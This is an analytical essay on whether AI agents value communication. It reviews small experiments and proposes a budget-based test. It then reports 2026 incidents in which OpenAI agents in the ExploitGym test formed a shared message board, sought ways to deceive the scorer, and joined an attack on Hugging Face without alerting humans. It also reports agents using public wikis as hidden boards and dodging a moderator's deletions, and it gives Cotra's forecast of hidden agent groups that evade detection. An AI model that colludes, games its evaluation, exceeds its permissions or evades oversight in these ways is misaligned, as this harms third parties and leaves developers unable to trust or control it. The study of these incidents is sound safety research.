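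Results also depended on which agents saw which others. In the games with conflicting interests, the worst arrangement of 40 links was two close-knit clusters with a narrow bridge between them, which lowered results by 13% to 33% compared with the best arrangement. Within each cluster, agents could reinforce one another's bad choices, and they saw little of what the rest of the group was doing.

The evidence comes from one small model and six games, three of each kind. The difference between the two kinds has a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible in a rank test with so few games. Still, the pattern fits Rogers' model, in which copying spreads without benefiting the population. It also weakens the idea that groups that exchange more information always outcompete others, because a group of free-riders might do better if its members knew less about one another.

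### A more decisive experiment

None of these studies tested agents that had ample resources and could choose between communication and other goods. Agents in Yadav and colleagues' study gave up nothing to send a message, so their messages did not show what they would give up to communicate. In the puzzle, sending a message used up a turn, but the agents had learned from the sample games when to send one. Buscemi and colleagues required their agents to send messages, and Ilami and Heydari chose what their agents could see.

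A more decisive experiment would give each agent a goal, a budget, and several things to spend the budget on, such as computing power, its own measurements, backups, protection against intruders, and a channel to other agents. The instructions would describe these options in random order and recommend none. Researchers could then vary the prices to measure how high communication ranks among an agent's goals, based on how much of everything else it would give up for the channel.

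The conductivity agent's expected error is 1/*C* + 1/*D*, where *C* is computing power and *D* is ageing data. With 100 units of computing power and 10 of data, another unit of data lowers the error about 92 times as much as another unit of computing power. If only other agents had the data, a rational agent would pay up to about 92 times as much for a unit of it as for a unit of computing power. An experiment could therefore test the claim by checking whether agents shift their spending from processors to the communication channel as their computing power grows. Agents that kept buying processors would count against it.

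In some runs, the other agents should have only copies of data that the agent being tested already holds, and its instructions should say so. An agent that values exchange only as a means would spend nothing on the channel. If it spent something anyway, that would suggest a habit or a liking for conversation. In other runs, the other agents should have new data, but the agent should be able to get the same data from its own instruments by spending the same amount. This would separate a preference for exchange from a preference for information. Researchers could also keep the channel open after the agent achieved its goal and see whether it continued to spend on it.

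Testing why agents send messages requires telling them truthfully whether anyone else can read their posts. Some agents would have readers and others would not. Every agent would also have a private notebook, so that it would not need to post messages as notes to itself. If agents posted more when they had readers, this would be evidence of intent, which the shared-store experiment could not provide. Varying whether readers can reply or pay would show what the senders hoped to gain, and adding a known chance of hostile readers would test the break-even rule.

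A model trained to work in teams may buy the channel because of that training, which would still complicate the results. Developers could compare otherwise similar models with and without such training. If both kinds spent more on useful exchange as they became more capable, and neither spent much on useless exchange, teamwork training would be a less likely explanation.

A basic version could combine scarce or ample computing power, new or duplicate data, and the presence or absence of readers. That makes eight conditions, or 400 runs per model with 50 runs per condition. The second version of the shared-store extension took 800 short runs and cost about $44, so a small study would be affordable, although longer tasks would cost more. Making sure that agents have enough computing power would be harder. Researchers could raise an agent's allowance until doubling it no longer improved the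 agent's score, then use that level for the ample condition.

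## The message boards that OpenAI's agents used in 2026

In 2026, agents in OpenAI's own tests exchanged information on a far larger scale than the agents in any of these studies, although nobody had given them a channel or told them to use one. In one case that July, outside researchers could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages, and the reasoning gives some evidence of why the agents wrote them.

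### A request for ideas

In early July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some found a shared place where they could leave text for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

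Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They warn that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigation's findings about motives are therefore less certain than its counts of messages.

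The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. Its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the hidden text. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have this unintended defect. The agent had known for about seven hours that it could write to the shared place, and had tried to use this to cheat on its task. It wrote to other agents only after concluding that the task was impossible and noticing that others were using the same place. It reasoned that some might have "same or related tasks", and its first message asked for ideas.

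This is how an agent would behave if it valued exchange only as a means. The agent had run out of options, other agents might know something it didn't, and posting a message took almost no effort. Others responded quickly, and three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were excited to find the board, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board by a different method about five hours earlier. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using improvised boards during training since May. One would expect repeated invention if communication is a convergent instrumental goal, but also if the agents are copies of a single model. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most or all of the others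 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

This behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's models. The law firm Steptoe cites tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate runs, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code repository into a shared message board. Both companies' models may have developed this behaviour because it is useful, or because the companies train them in similar ways.

### What the agents wrote

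Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening words. Of the 63,363 messages they classed as information, questions or results, 59% shared information or ideas, 30% were questions or requests, and 11% reported results. The first group also includes replies, greetings and acknowledgements, so not all of it was new information. Questions were very common on the first evening, but later messages mostly shared information. At least 24,778 messages were to or from a named agent, so a large share of the traffic was conversation rather than announcements to everyone.

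The agents also tried to make exchange more efficient. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent set up a personal mailbox to avoid searching the whole list for replies, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, and this time others used it and set up their own. Agents also developed ways to send files in pieces and to ask others to pause work on something they shared.

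Many messages were so short that an outsider would struggle to understand them, yet other agents seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Instances with the same inputs have little to tell one another, but these agents had different tasks, had tried different things, and had different amounts of their budgets left.

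The board also let an agent's work continue after its run ended. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived and asked for its notes, offering credit and collaboration in return. PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget and the new agent had plenty, so PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent "can take over research" and sent its findings in a compressed file. The new agent thanked it and skipped a check that the notes showed had already been done.

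The two agents had identical tasks and therefore nearly the same goal, so handing over the notes was an easy decision. The newcomer later organised a large part of the board's work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

### Help with no return

Many agents helped others whose tasks differed from their own. Wijk and colleagues report that in most cases agents shared discoveries freely, even though this had no clear benefit for their own tasks. They found only a few explicit trades, such as an offer to look after another agent's files if it did the same. By contrast, the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment treated information as something to bargain with.

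In the clearest cases of agents helping other agents, the helper would no longer be running when the help arrived. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agent could not see how the automated scorer handled the submission. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board what the scorer did. One agent added such a program after noting that it was "not useful to us, but shared pool", and another called its contribution altruistic.

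Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks. The board's organisers looked for volunteers to test methods that might permanently disable the volunteer's run, and several runs ended this way. One agent that had promised to run such a test tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead.

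The organisers mostly recruited agents with little to lose. They preferred agents near the end of their budgets, and many volunteers believed they had already done something that would disqualify them. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent in this position needs to care only slightly about others to volunteer. Suppose a test would raise the chance of success of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, which would produce three extra successes on average. An agent with a 60% chance of passing its own task should volunteer only if it values another agent's success at least a fifth as much as its own. An agent with a 3% chance should volunteer even if it values another's success only a hundredth as much.

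Concern for others was also not the most common reason for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the hour when the most agents did. An agent could have several reasons. The researchers did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
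| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents wanted information that might help them with their own tasks, and about a fifth also mentioned helping others. These figures cover the agents' reasons for deciding to attack, and they may have had other reasons for writing messages.

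Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding, by which they meant agents concentrating on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the work that would benefit everyone. They do not report how many agents read the board without posting, which would be a different kind of free-riding.

### Reasons for holding back

Agent 49903, which first suggested leaving a reporting program behind, decided not to use one itself. It had planned a more ambitious version that might also have helped it to pass. It later estimated that this version would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. It deleted the program minutes before finishing. By then, several agents had already acted on its suggestion.

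Unlike many of the volunteers, 49903 thought it had a good chance of passing, so it had more to lose. Its decision fits the break-even rule and suggests that agents shared freely partly because most sharing risked nothing.

At least one agent considered keeping a discovery to itself. It had found a way to access some records and thought it should "not expose recipe until we've read trajectory", because if many agents used the method, someone might block it. Sharing information about an opportunity is less worthwhile when others can use the opportunity up. The robots in Floreano and colleagues' arena faced a similar problem when a light attracted too many others to the food.

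Agents also warned one another not to read certain things, because they believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had seen the answer before obtaining it in the intended way. They called such agents "poisoned", and some tried to keep newcomers from seeing the answers to their tasks. As in the insurance example, the danger was that someone else would know what the agent knew. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of harm, because it assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent has learned.

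By 13 July, agents had begun to question who was writing to them. One reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that the other agent had not intended. Another pointed out that anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent planned to sign only important decisions, which would limit the extra work. At least one other acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

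The agents showed almost no interest in telling humans what was happening, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone, but none of them did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. The agents mainly wrote to those who could help them or whom they wanted to help. If they had a general desire to share information, more of them should have looked for a way to reach people.

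### A mistake the board could not correct

Within hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out how to derive the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving the task. They held these answers back because they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Agents spent several days on this problem, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

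Hundreds of agents looked for deceptive ways to pass a check that they had imagined, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. Messages helped spread the mistake. For example, PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict when it handed over its notes. An isolated agent might have made the same mistake after reading the same paper, especially if it was a copy of the same model, but it could not have recruited hundreds of others to work on the problem.

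Agents on the board were better at correcting mistakes that they could test. Some agents' workspaces occasionally restarted without warning, and agents first blamed a memory shortage, but they dropped this explanation after others reported restarts without one. When a wave of restarts didn't come at the time one agent had predicted, others quickly rejected the theory behind the prediction. Agents couldn't test the belief about the scorer this way, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. Park and colleagues' teams had the same difficulty, and gained nothing from sharing when they received the official score only at the end.

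It is hard to tell whether exchanging information helped these agents achieve their goals. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. But by 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to deceive the scorer, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

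### Answers on public wikis

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd published evidence of an earlier case, in which agents used DSEwiki, a little-used German website for programmers, as a message board. Their paper, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, reports that agents posted there over six weeks under 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves. The number of agents may be different, since one agent can use several names and several agents can choose the same one.

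noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a post on a company's blog, puts the total at around 18,000 messages on public wikis. It reports that the agents had to answer questions within a time limit and that their task contained no instruction to collaborate. They nevertheless asked for answers, pooled their results and left instructions for agents that would arrive later.

According to the programmer Simon Willison's timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents first posted on DSEwiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. The researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) think OpenAI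 probably intervened after learning of the posts.

Willison infers from the messages that the time limit was the main reason for sharing. Suppose ten agents have the same ten questions, and each question takes six minutes to research. An agent working alone needs an hour. If each agent researches a different question and posts the answer, they can all finish in little more than six minutes. Agents short of time would therefore have good reason to share answers and to protect the pages where they post them.

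The four researchers had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they had to infer why the agents shared what they did. Even an agent that asked for an answer and later posted one might have been returning a favour, helping its peers or repeating a habit.

Habit is a serious possibility, because OpenAI was apparently still training the agents. Willison suggests that so many of them may have found the same obscure website because training had taught the model where to look. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training would have made later ones more likely to go there. An agent could then have visited the wiki without working out that other agents might be useful. The wiki may instead have been what game theorists call a focal point, a meeting place that separate agents choose because each expects the others to choose it. The noze post, under the heading "A focal point, not a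 consciousness", favours this explanation.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who found more sites where agents had gathered, the first within hours. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried many venues and methods and had been active both before and after the period his team first described. Fortune adds that researchers believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to use the web, but not to use it as a message board.

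OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" on 5 September. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, the company says it had considered the case similar to examples it had already published of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend). It also says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promises a framework. The statement doesn't address why the agents shared answers or whether training had rewarded them for it.

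### What the agents lacked

Most of the agents in these two cases lacked something important, unlike the well-resourced agents in the claim. The wiki agents were short of time, and many of the July agents needed a solution that did not exist. Their behaviour is good evidence that agents in difficulty seek help from one another, which is a weaker claim than that well-resourced agents pursue communication as an instrumental goal.

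Some of the July agents had large budgets left, which makes them closer to the agents in the claim, and they kept communicating. PHASEONE10841's successor used its budget to organise others. An agent that became one of the main coordinators of the attack reasoned that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". Another decided that it could do exploratory work for others because it had plenty of budget left. Agents that were running out more often handed over their notes or volunteered for dangerous tests. These examples suggest that a larger budget changed what agents contributed more than whether they contributed, but the researchers chose them from a huge amount of material and did not measure how communication varied with budget.

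Wijk and colleagues do not report how many of the board's participants had solvable tasks, so it is unknown whether agents with such tasks were less interested in talking. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. During the board's first hours, however, most messages were about finding valid solutions, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams to solve them or cheat on them. Those tasks may still have been impossible, since PHASEONE10841 had also spent hours on its task before concluding that it was impossible.

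The transcripts also came mainly from a search for agents that had used the main board. The 1,200 participants were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others may never have found the board. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined the attack. This shows how strongly the board influenced its members, but not what share of agents would seek out other agents in the first place. No one could observe what an agent would do after achieving its goal, because its run ended when it submitted its answer.

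Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion from the July case. In an essay giving her personal view, she wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cases of cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved single agents that changed a test or read a file of answers. Before the investigation, she had thought that perhaps a few agents had broken out separately. She had seen reports of agents leaving notes for one another, but assumed that these were garbled or that agents had occasionally come across files others had written. The scale of the messaging surprised her, as did the agents' willingness to help one another at their own risk, which she calls "peer altruism".

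She expects that within six months, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. She thinks the July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, but could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

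A reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to complete its task finds it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. Willison likewise calls the attack on Hugging Face accidental. The reader's explanation fits PHASEONE10841's first request for ideas and 49903's decision to protect its own submission. It fits less well with the cases that support Cotra's interpretation, in which agents helped others after their own tasks could no longer benefit.

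Those agents still may not have valued exchange for its own sake. Most of them said they wanted to help their peers, and messages were a way to do that. One agent that built a tool for another's task gave "the intellectual value" as a reason, in the researchers' paraphrase, but this seems to have been unusual.

Training could explain much of the helpfulness. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions; one reasoned that it "should obey collective". Models trained this way might help other agents whether or not doing so served any goal of their own. Similarly, the agents in the shared-store experiment checked their workspace again mainly because they were instructed to.

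The investigation did not cover how training had shaped the agents. Repeating the July test with solvable tasks, different budgets or a model without training in collaboration would help separate these explanations. Researchers could do this with other models, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model that most of the July agents ran on, and has restricted research access to it.
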